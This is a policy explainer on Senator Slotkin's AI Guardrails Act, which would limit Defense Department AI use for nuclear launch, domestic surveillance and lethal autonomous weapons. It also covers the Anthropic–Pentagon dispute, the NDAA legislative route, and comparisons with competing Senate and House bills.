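# The AI Guardrails Act in Congress: Reception and Legislative Prospects

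## What is the AI Guardrails Act, and how could it become law?

The AI Guardrails Act is a bill in the U.S. Congress that would set legal limits on the Defense Department's use of artificial intelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced it as S. 4113 on 17 March 2026, without cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) covers the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons, the monitoring of people in the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these systems can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Secretary of Defense could waive the limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the limits in the other two areas. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, which writes the chamber's defense policy legislation.

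Slotkin worked as a CIA analyst and then a Pentagon official before entering the House in 2019 and the Senate in 2025. She sits on the committee that received her bill, so she can offer amendments there and vote on them. In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026), the press release for the bill, she argued that Congress is "behind" in limiting AI and should start with the Pentagon. She also said the United States must win the AI race against China, and presented the limits as part of that effort.

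### The dispute that prompted the bill

The bill followed a dispute between the Defense Department and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the events based on undisputed evidence. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

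In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026.

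During those talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. The Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that ordered its acquisition office to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The same memorandum called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under such a clause, the vendor has no say over particular uses. The department may use a model in any way the law allows, so it decides for itself where Congress has not legislated.

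Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

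Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for the two limits. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought present models were not reliable enough to run them, but he also thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense and had offered joint research to improve their reliability. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle, and he also pointed to a gap in the law. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble such scattered data into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a mass scale. Amodei argued that if this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Slotkin's bill addresses the same gap, since its surveillance limit applies wherever the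 data came from.

On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. It sued in two courts on 9 March because the Defense Department had relied on two statutes. Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March.

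The two courts have since disagreed. On 27 August Judge Lin held the designation under the first statute unlawful, in part because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The case summary *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) lists the proceedings in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, as ongoing in October. On 25 September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute. That ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s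 Case Next?*) still treated the request as undecided on 20 November.

Both cases concern how the government may treat a vendor, so neither can settle what the department may do with AI. Judge Lin wrote that the department remains free to choose another vendor. Even if Anthropic won both cases completely, the Pentagon could still buy a different company's model on "any lawful use" terms and use it for the purposes Anthropic had refused.

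BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports Slotkin's view that the clash might never have happened if the limits had already been law. That is plausible for surveillance, where a statutory ban would have made Anthropic's contract term largely redundant. It is less convincing for weapons, because Anthropic wanted its models kept out of fully autonomous weapons for now, while Slotkin's bill would allow such weapons under a standard of human judgment. Hegseth also objected to any supplier having a veto, and a statute would not have removed that objection if the supplier still wanted terms stricter than the law.

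### Directive 3000.09 and the weakness of department policy

The Pentagon replied to Anthropic that it already had rules against both uses. For weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", the department's own policy on developing and using them, first issued in 2012 and last updated on 25 January 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for new systems. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined.

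A directive binds officers and civilian staff on the authority of the department's leaders, who can amend, suspend or replace it without asking Congress. For example, Hegseth's January memorandum created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow the adoption of AI, and it told the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The memorandum does not name Directive 3000.09, but the directive is a non-statutory requirement. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the department to rewrite it.

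A statute stays in force when a secretary leaves, and only another act of Congress can repeal it. The board could not waive it. A statute would also narrow an "any lawful use" contract, because the clause would no longer cover a use that Congress had forbidden. The department, by contrast, can revise a policy without changing the contract.

The bill would put the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law without clarifying what it requires. The department could no longer delete the standard, but Pentagon lawyers would be the first to interpret it. For other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, the bill refers to the directive by its 2023 date, so a looser directive issued later would presumably not loosen the law.

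### Two routes to enactment

S. 4113 could pass on its own. The Armed Services Committee would have to send it to the full Senate, the majority leader would have to give it floor time, and the House would have to pass the same text before it went to the president. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, found no matching House bill when it covered the bill's introduction.

Most bills fail at the first of these steps, usually without a vote. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred at most become law. Committee chairs decide which bills their committees take up, and the majority party's leaders control the floor schedule. Republicans hold these positions in both chambers in the Congress that began in January 2025, so a bill with a single Democratic sponsor depends on Republicans for every hearing and vote. Senate floor time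 is scarce, and a few determined opponents can use up days on a minor measure. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

The other route is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since the early 1960s, and members try to add their smaller defense bills to it. All or part of S. 4113 could become law this way even if the bill itself never left committee. Slotkin seems to have planned on this from the start. BGR reported her as saying that her bill would open the discussion of AI contracts in the year's NDAA.

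### The steps of the NDAA

Each chamber begins with a base text, the draft that committee leaders put forward before other members offer amendments. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released theirs on 26 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Starting in the base text is a big advantage because a provision there stays unless a majority votes to remove it, whereas an amendment needs a majority to be added.

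Committee members consider the amendments at markup, the session in which they revise the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The Senate committee does most of this work in private, so it is hard for outsiders to follow how a particular limit gained or lost support. In June 2026, the full committee and six of its seven subcommittees met in closed session. Each committee then files its bill with a report, which often contains additional instructions, for example that the Pentagon brief Congress on some subject. These instructions carry political weight but are not law, so a limit on AI that appears only in a committee report would not legally bind the Pentagon.

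On the House floor, the NDAA needs a rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. The Rules Committee proposed a rule for the fiscal 2027 bill that would have allowed 312 amendments, but the House voted it down on 30 June, so debate could not begin on those terms. A rule can also attach unrelated legislation. This one would have added a disputed bill on voter eligibility to the NDAA before it went to the Senate. A dispute like that can delay an AI provision even when nobody objects to the provision itself.

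The Senate has no such rule, and its members can keep debating until 60 of the 100 vote to limit debate, a step called cloture. The majority leader may need 60 votes to take the bill up and 60 again to bring it to a final vote. Neither party has that many seats, so the Senate's NDAA usually has to be acceptable to a fair number of senators in both parties. This gives the minority some influence over the bill's contents, far more than it has over the fate of a stand-alone bill.

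The two chambers never pass identical versions. Negotiators, led by the senior members of the two Armed Services Committees, write a compromise text, sometimes in a formal conference and often in private talks. They can keep a provision, rewrite it, reduce it to a reporting requirement or drop it. A provision that only one chamber adopted is especially likely to be weakened or dropped. Both chambers then vote on the compromise as a whole, and in practice members have little chance to change it.

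The president can sign or veto the final bill. Since fiscal 1977, the NDAA has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the service lists six fiscal years in which a defense authorization became law after a veto. A president who dislikes one section on AI would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop it at this stage, so it is much easier for the White House to press the negotiators to remove the section beforehand.

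## What would the bill forbid, and what would it still allow?

S. 4113 would ban a few uses of AI and leave nearly everything else to the Defense Department. Slotkin called the bill "a neat five pages" in NBC News' *Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduces bill to draw red lines for AI use*, and said she kept it short on purpose because AI, like every tool, has both helpful and dangerous uses.

Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military lead, while making sure that the Defense Department's AI is secure and reliable. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The bill's one-page summary adds that the department must develop and field AI "at speed and at scale". Pentagon lawyers could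 cite the opening clause to justify a narrow reading of the limits that follow it.

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. That includes image-recognition software and older targeting programs as well as chatbots. The limits would apply only to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

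### Nuclear weapons

The department could not use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Execution is the last step, after sensors pick up a possible attack, analysts assess the warning, planners prepare options and the president chooses among them. The ban clearly covers an AI system that could fire a missile by itself. It does not mention the earlier steps, so the department could still use AI to judge whether a warning is real, draw up target lists or recommend a response. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced in June would also ban AI in nuclear targeting, according to Liang.

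Senator Elissa Slotkin's office said in a press release that the bill is meant to ensure that "the decision to launch nuclear weapons rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief". The legal text is narrower, since it mentions neither the decision nor the president. A president with a few minutes to decide could rely entirely on an AI system's assessment without breaking this law, as long as people carried out the order. But the ban has no exceptions, and nobody could waive it in wartime.

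### Surveillance in the United States

The second limit covers "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" individuals or groups in the United States. The department could use AI for these purposes only with an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This requirement would apply to data from any source, including public posts, purchased records and other agencies.

The bill does not define the test. The word "articulable" recalls *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to stop and frisk a person based on "specific and articulable facts". That is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. The bill requires a "legal basis" rather than suspicion, so a statute that authorizes some kind of monitoring might be enough even if nobody suspects the person of anything. The bill would not require a judge to approve the basis or an official to write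 it down.

Even so, the test would rule out a good deal. If investigators suspected a contractor of passing secrets, they could legally have an AI system assemble the contractor's movements from purchased phone data, because they could explain why they chose this person. They could not run the same system on the phone data of everyone in Detroit to look for unusual patterns, because they would have no such explanation for most of those people. The rule for groups is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a legal basis for watching an organization would count as "individualized" for each of its members.

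A second sentence bans the use of AI "solely" to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment or the lawful exercise of other rights, and no legal basis can override this ban. The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. If the department used AI to watch a protest outside a base and cited base security as a second purpose, the ban would probably not apply, and the department would only have to meet the general test.

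Slotkin's release describes this part as a ban on using AI "to spy on Americans" and on "domestic mass surveillance". Neither phrase is in the bill, which would protect people based on where they are. It would cover a foreign student in Michigan but not an American living in Berlin. It would also apply to surveillance of a single person, not just mass surveillance.

This limit is so broad that it could hinder ordinary security work. Read literally, it might cover software that scans the department's own networks for signs of a disloyal employee, since the software watches everyone without a specific reason to watch each person. Slotkin does not seem to want that result. In the interview *Sen. Slotkin* (Schneider, 2026), she gave collecting information about employees faster as an example of acceptable AI use. But the bill has no exception for employees, so the department would have to argue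 that its general authority over its staff and networks is a sufficient legal basis. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, raised a related concern about Anthropic's restrictions, which was that intelligence agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find real threats. The same concern applies to S. 4113, which makes no exception for public data.

### Lethal force by autonomous weapons

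The press release and the bill differ most on weapons. According to the release, the bill would ban the department from "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization". The bill itself would ban lethal force by autonomous weapon systems "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". In Slotkin's one-page summary, people set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force.

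A hypothetical mission shows the difference. It comes from *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by retired Army lieutenant general Eric Wesley and defense technology executive Aaron Poynton. A commander lets an autonomous system attack enemy armored vehicles for one hour inside a fixed area. The commander sets the rules of engagement, the features of a valid target, how confident the system must be before it fires, and the procedure for aborting. The system then chooses and attacks vehicles without further human approval.

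This mission would be illegal if "human authorization" means that a person approves each attack. If it means that a person orders the mission, almost any mission would be legal, including this one, because commanders order every mission. Most readers of the release would probably assume the first meaning. Slotkin encouraged that reading in June, when she told Schneider that the human should remain the decision maker, "the guy or gal who presses the button".

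The bill's actual wording would allow the mission if the department considered the commander's advance decisions "appropriate" and supervised the system in some way. Like Directive 3000.09, it does not require a person to approve each target. The words "and supervision" may add a requirement, because a commander can exercise judgment before launch but nobody can supervise a drone in the ordinary sense after it loses radio contact. Pentagon lawyers could reply that the appropriate level of supervision for such a drone is low, or that careful programming provides it.

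The standard's flexibility has some advantages. A ship's defenses against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react, while a drone looking for individuals in a city is much riskier. Other bills account for this by exempting defensive systems, while S. 4113 lets "appropriate" mean different things for different weapons. The disadvantage is that the bill sets no minimum for human involvement. It puts no weapon or target off limits, and the department would decide for itself how much involvement was enough.

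The limit also does not apply to systems that recommend targets for people to approve. The main example is the Maven Smart System, the department's AI platform for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) cites a New Yorker finding that a user needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Because a person makes those clicks, the weapon used is not autonomous. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that the prohibitions in all the Senate bills leave out most of the AI likely to affect civilians in war, including the software that helps people choose targets.

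### The waiver

The Secretary of Defense could waive the limit on autonomous weapons for a particular system, but could not delegate that decision. A waiver could last up to one year, as could each renewal. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a weapon could presumably stay in service for many years.

To issue a waiver, the secretary would have to certify in writing to Congress's defense committees that "extraordinary circumstances" make the waiver necessary for national security. The secretary would also have to certify that the system is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions.

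Congress would receive notice within five days after the secretary issued a waiver to develop or field a system. It would receive another after any substantial change to the system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. Each notice would have to explain the reason for the waiver and describe the weapon, its test results, where and when the military would use it, how operators switch it on and off, and how the department would monitor it afterward. The notice would be unclassified, but the secretary could add a classified annex.

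Congress would have no vote on the waiver. The secretary would have to submit a certification as a condition of the waiver, but could do so up to five days after issuing it, and by then the weapon might already have killed someone. Gillibrand's bill would generally require 15 days' notice before the department used AI in its most consequential operations, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

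The bill allows any autonomous weapon with "appropriate" human judgment and supervision, so a secretary needs a waiver only for a weapon that lacks them. A secretary who reads "appropriate" loosely would seldom need one. The rules on certification, testing and notice apply only to waived systems, so the department could avoid all of them by deciding that a weapon already meets the standard. Just Security credits S. 4113 with going further than broader testing provisions elsewhere because it compares machines with people, but the bill does not require that comparison for autonomous weapons in general.

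### Can a test show that the machine is no worse?

In a hypothetical test, an autonomous weapon makes 3 errors in 200 trials, an observed error rate of 1.5%. Trained operators make 4 errors in 200 equivalent trials, a rate of 2%. On those figures, the secretary might certify that the weapon's error rate does not exceed the human rate.

Chance could easily have produced this result. If the machine and the operators had the same error rate, each of the seven errors would have been equally likely to fall on either side. An odd number of errors can't be split evenly, so the machine would have made fewer errors exactly half the time. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about which is better. Two more errors by the machine would have reversed the order.

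A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. For the difference between the two rates, an approximate 95% interval is

(1.5% − 2%) ± 1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) = −0.5 ± 2.6 percentage points.

So the data are compatible with the machine being about 3 points better than the operators or about 2 points worse. A 2-point difference is large when the human rate is only about 2%.

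A machine less accurate than its operators would often pass such a test. If the machine's true error rate were 3% and the operators' were 2%, the machine would make no more errors than the operators in about three out of ten tests of this size. Testers would need roughly 10,800 trials on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1.5% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Simulations could supply many of those trials, but the bill calls for realistic testing, and it would be hard to put human crews through thousands of realistic engagements.

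The bill requires test results that "demonstrate" that the machine's error rate is no higher, but it does not set a number of trials or a level of confidence. A strict secretary could take "demonstrate" to mean statistical proof, while a lenient one could send Congress a result of 3 errors against 4.

The choice of test also matters. Wesley and Poynton, in Small Wars Journal, cite a retired general's recollection that a young soldier who correctly identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Just Security cites early tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. The first comparison would favor a waiver, but the second would rule one out. Neither is a good guide to how a current weapon would perform, and recognizing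 a vehicle is only part of carrying out a commander's intent.

A machine with the same error rate as a human can also make more errors in total, because it works faster. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. The bill would treat a campaign with 100 targets and one with 1,000 alike, although at a constant error rate of 2%, the first would produce two expected errors and the second would produce 20.

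### Criticism of the wording

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automated warfare, made the sharpest criticism of S. 4113. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, he called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole "likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". He also complained that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary approve high-consequence uses of AI. Under S. 4113, only the secretary could issue a waiver.

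Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association took a more favorable view of both bills. He called their exceptions "very strict", since senior officials would need a credible explanation to use them, though he conceded that a determined department would always find a way around Congress. The conditions for a waiver are fairly strict, but this does not answer González's objection, because they do not help if the department can meet the basic standard without a waiver. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thought waivers were the wrong tool for weapons that could kill civilians with little human involvement. He would rather have Congress vote on whether to allow each system.

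Others criticized the same phrase in other texts. On 3 June, three advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Armed Services Committees about the directive and the draft NDAA, asking that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). S. 4113 would not meet that demand. Commenting on a separate NDAA provision by Senator Mark Kelly, Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that putting the directive into law was necessary but insufficient. Without ways to hold people accountable, he said, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

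The case that such limits are too restrictive also comes mostly from debates over other measures. Wesley and Poynton wrote about H.R. 9729, a bipartisan House bill of 17 July that calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when force is intentionally lethal. They warned that if the military interpreted this as rigidly requiring real-time approval, it could get Americans killed and even increase civilian deaths. An exhausted operator with seconds to decide may confirm whatever the machine suggests. They also argued that adversaries might not accept the same limits. Poynton runs a defense technology company, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

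These arguments have little force against S. 4113, because it does not require real-time approval. Its standard leaves room for the advance planning that Wesley and Poynton prefer, and its waiver depends on how machines perform compared with people, as they recommend. They also wanted two restrictions that Slotkin's bill lacks. They would apply the strongest requirements for human review to systems that operate in populated areas or select human targets, and would ban any system whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct.

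Slotkin has defended the bill as a middle course. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, she said she wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits". She told Schneider that Congress should legislate so that no single secretary or company could make the rules "too onerous or too lax". The bans on nuclear launch and surveillance serve that aim fairly well, but the weapons limit does so less well because each new secretary could interpret "appropriate" differently.

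### Who would enforce it?

S. 4113 sets no penalties and creates no offense for using AI in a forbidden way, though existing military law would still apply to an unlawful killing. González asked what would happen to military personnel who broke either Senate bill, and said there would be little point if the answer was a reprimand. S. 4113 also does not bar spending on the forbidden uses, although Congress often includes spending bans in defense bills.

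The bill gives private people no right to sue. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have refused to infer such a right unless Congress meant to create one. A person who suspected illegal surveillance could try a constitutional claim or a general challenge to agency action, but would first have to show that the department was probably watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show this.

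Outsiders would also struggle to discover a violation. Apart from the notices about waivers, S. 4113 requires no audits, records of use or reports to Congress. According to the press release, the safeguards "would apply across the full AI lifecycle", including testing and monitoring after deployment, but the bill sets detailed requirements of that kind only in its section on waivers. The directive's own rules would still apply to autonomous weapons. Just Security found that S. 4113 was the only one of the Senate proposals that included nothing to ensure that operators understand the systems they use. Suppliers may not be able to detect violations either, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude.

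A bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would go further by protecting people who report misuse of AI and giving them confidential channels to do it, according to MeriTalk. The department would also have to review its existing autonomous systems and might have to suspend, modify or retire any that broke the rules, The Debrief reported.

Under S. 4113, enforcement would depend mainly on the department's own lawyers and inspector general, and on congressional committees willing to hold hearings or withhold money. A president might resist even the duty to notify Congress. When President Trump signed the previous year's NDAA, he objected to several sections that required certifications or notices before certain military actions. He wrote in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) that such provisions apply only where advance notice is feasible and consistent with his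 powers as commander in chief. He was not addressing S. 4113, whose notices would be easier to comply with because they could come after a waiver. But the waiver itself requires the secretary's certification, and a president could claim the same freedom to act without it.

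## Who in Congress supported the bill, and who offered something else?

Slotkin introduced S. 4113 alone, and no senator is known to have joined her since. The American Institute of Physics, which follows science legislation, counted no cosponsors as of 7 June 2026. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), from the Washington law firm Steptoe, still listed only Slotkin on 3 August, but this is weaker evidence because the tracker often names only a bill's lead sponsor. For example, it lists only Senator Chris Coons for a bill he introduced with Senator Jack Reed. As of 31 August, the latest action on S. 4113 was still its referral to the Armed Services Committee in March.

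The bill also seems to have no House companion. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4113* (2026) showed none on 22 June, and Steptoe's August tracker, which pairs the House and Senate versions of many other bills, listed no House number for this one.

The lack of cosponsors is weak evidence of how much support the limits had. Two other Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, also introduced their military AI bills alone, and Coons had only Reed as a cosponsor. Slotkin was trying to get the limits into the NDAA, and cosponsors on a separate bill would not have helped her much with that.

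A bill with a similar name, the GUARDRAILS Act, did attract cosponsors. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced it on 26 March as S. 4216, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026). It would repeal President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and does not address weapons or the Pentagon. PolicyRisk (2026), a legislative tracking site, lists five Democratic cosponsors: Coons, Lisa Blunt Rochester, Christopher Murphy, Andy Kim and Tammy Duckworth. The two bills are easy to confuse, and LegiPlex lists Schatz's as an earlier version of Slotkin's, although he introduced his nine days later.

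### What Republicans said

Republicans said very little about S. 4113 in public. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, does not seem to have commented on it, and neither do Tom Cotton, Mike Rounds or Joni Ernst, three other Republicans on the committee. Senators seldom comment on a bill from the other party before it gets a hearing, and this committee wrote most of its defense bill in private, so the lack of public comment is not evidence that Republicans oppose S. 4113.

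Slotkin had tried to make the bill easy for Republicans to accept. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) noted that her summary presented the limits as consistent with the Trump administration's AI plan. In early June she told NOTUS that she expected her bill to go into the base text of the NDAA, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said. As a committee member she was in a good position to know, but she named no Republican who agreed with her, and as the sponsor she had an interest in calling the bill uncontroversial.

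The committee's Republican majority accepted limits on military AI into the base text, although Liang reported that the wording came largely from the Coons-Reed bill. The majority could have kept such limits out, so its leaders were at least willing to tolerate them. Their acceptance is better evidence of Republican views than the lack of public comment, but it does not show what any individual senator thought of Slotkin's version.

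A few Republicans have backed related measures. Cotton joined Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on the WARP Act, which would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and readiness of its troops. Rounds sponsored a bill that would require Cyber Command to plan its work with industry on AI for cyber operations. Neither bill would forbid any use of AI. In 2023, Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, joined three Democrats in seeking a ban similar to the nuclear limit, but he has since left Congress.

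The Republican proposal closest to Slotkin's weapons limit came from the House. On 17 July Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, who won Slotkin's old seat in 2024, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729) with two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California. "We must establish safeguards now," Barrett said in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For its first five years, the bill would require commanders to check any AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. It would exempt missile defense.

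Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. His bill is less strict, since its wording might accept human oversight in place of approval. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Representative Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase that weakens Slotkin's limit. H.R. 9729 deals only with weapons, so it is not a companion to S. 4113.

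### The other Democratic bills

By 8 June Democrats had put forward four alternatives to S. 4113:

- Gillibrand, who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on 2 June.
- Schiff introduced the HALO Act, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June.
- Coons and Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) the same day. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon.
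- Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill that AI Brief's *Senators push new human-control rules for military AI* (2026) calls the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act.

| Bill | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance in the United States | Autonomous weapons | Waivers and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin (S. 4113) | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation | Requires an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Lethal force requires appropriate human judgment and supervision | Secretary may waive the weapons limit for up to a year at a time |
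| Gillibrand (S. 4656) | No AI in choosing targets or carrying out a launch or detonation | Bans most AI analysis of individual U.S. persons | Bans most of them, including their development | No waiver by the secretary; Congress must approve further systems |
| Schiff (S. 4697) | A human must stay in the chain of decisions | Generally requires a court order to track location; restricts purchases of personal data | Allows them under a named commander, usually after senior review | No waiver, but broad exemptions |
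| Coons-Reed (S. 4707) | No AI decision to start a launch | Requires a warrant | Lethal force requires appropriate human judgment | None reported |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | None reported | None reported | Requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | None reported |

### Nuclear weapons

Slotkin's bill would bar AI from carrying out a nuclear launch, while the Coons-Reed bill, as Steptoe summarizes it, would bar AI from deciding to begin one. If the president ordered an attack and an AI system fired the missiles, Slotkin's bill would forbid it, but the Coons-Reed bill might not, because a person had made the decision. If an AI system made the decision and officers carried it out by hand, the Coons-Reed bill would forbid it, but Slotkin's might not. A law with both bans would cover both cases.

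Gillibrand's added ban on nuclear targeting would affect peacetime planning. Her bill also has a drafting problem, because one section requires a senior official to approve the use of AI for nuclear targeting or launch, while a later section prohibits both uses outright. The prohibition would presumably prevail, but Pentagon lawyers could use the overlap to argue otherwise.

Schiff's version has the broadest scope. It covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, so it would apply to the early warnings and attack options that Slotkin's bill leaves out. But its restriction is the weakest, because it only forbids removing a human from the chain. The department could let AI do nearly all of the analysis as long as an officer passed on the results.

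### Surveillance

Slotkin's bill would let the department decide for itself whether it had a legal basis for using AI to reconstruct the movements of the contractor suspected of passing secrets. The Coons-Reed bill would require investigators to get a warrant, according to Steptoe. Schiff would generally require a court order or warrant for that person.

Gillibrand's bill instead lists the kinds of analysis it would ban. The department could not use AI to match a person's identity across datasets, map their routines or contacts, give them a risk score, or build a dossier on them. It could still use AI for force protection or counterintelligence against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat", an exception that might well cover the contractor. Her bill also exempts defensive cybersecurity work, so it partly addresses the routine scanning of military networks, a problem that Slotkin's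 bill leaves open.

Gillibrand's limits protect only "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) who are in the country. Unlike Slotkin's, they would not cover a foreign student.

As written, Schiff's bill has the broadest restrictions. It would forbid using AI to infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation, immigration status or politics, or to detect their emotions. Other federal agencies would have to follow the same rules when they received Defense Department data or analysis, whereas Slotkin's limits apply only to the department itself. The department also could not buy personal data on Americans if doing so would violate the act, UPI (2026) reported.

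Two exemptions could undo much of the effect of Schiff's surveillance rules. One is for "unarmed platforms", and the other is for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. Read literally, the first would cover an unarmed drone filming a protest, and the second might cover software that sorts phone records by itself. Schiff is very unlikely to have wanted that. The exemptions make sense for his rules on weapons, and the drafters seem to have applied them to the surveillance section without considering the effect.

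### Autonomous weapons

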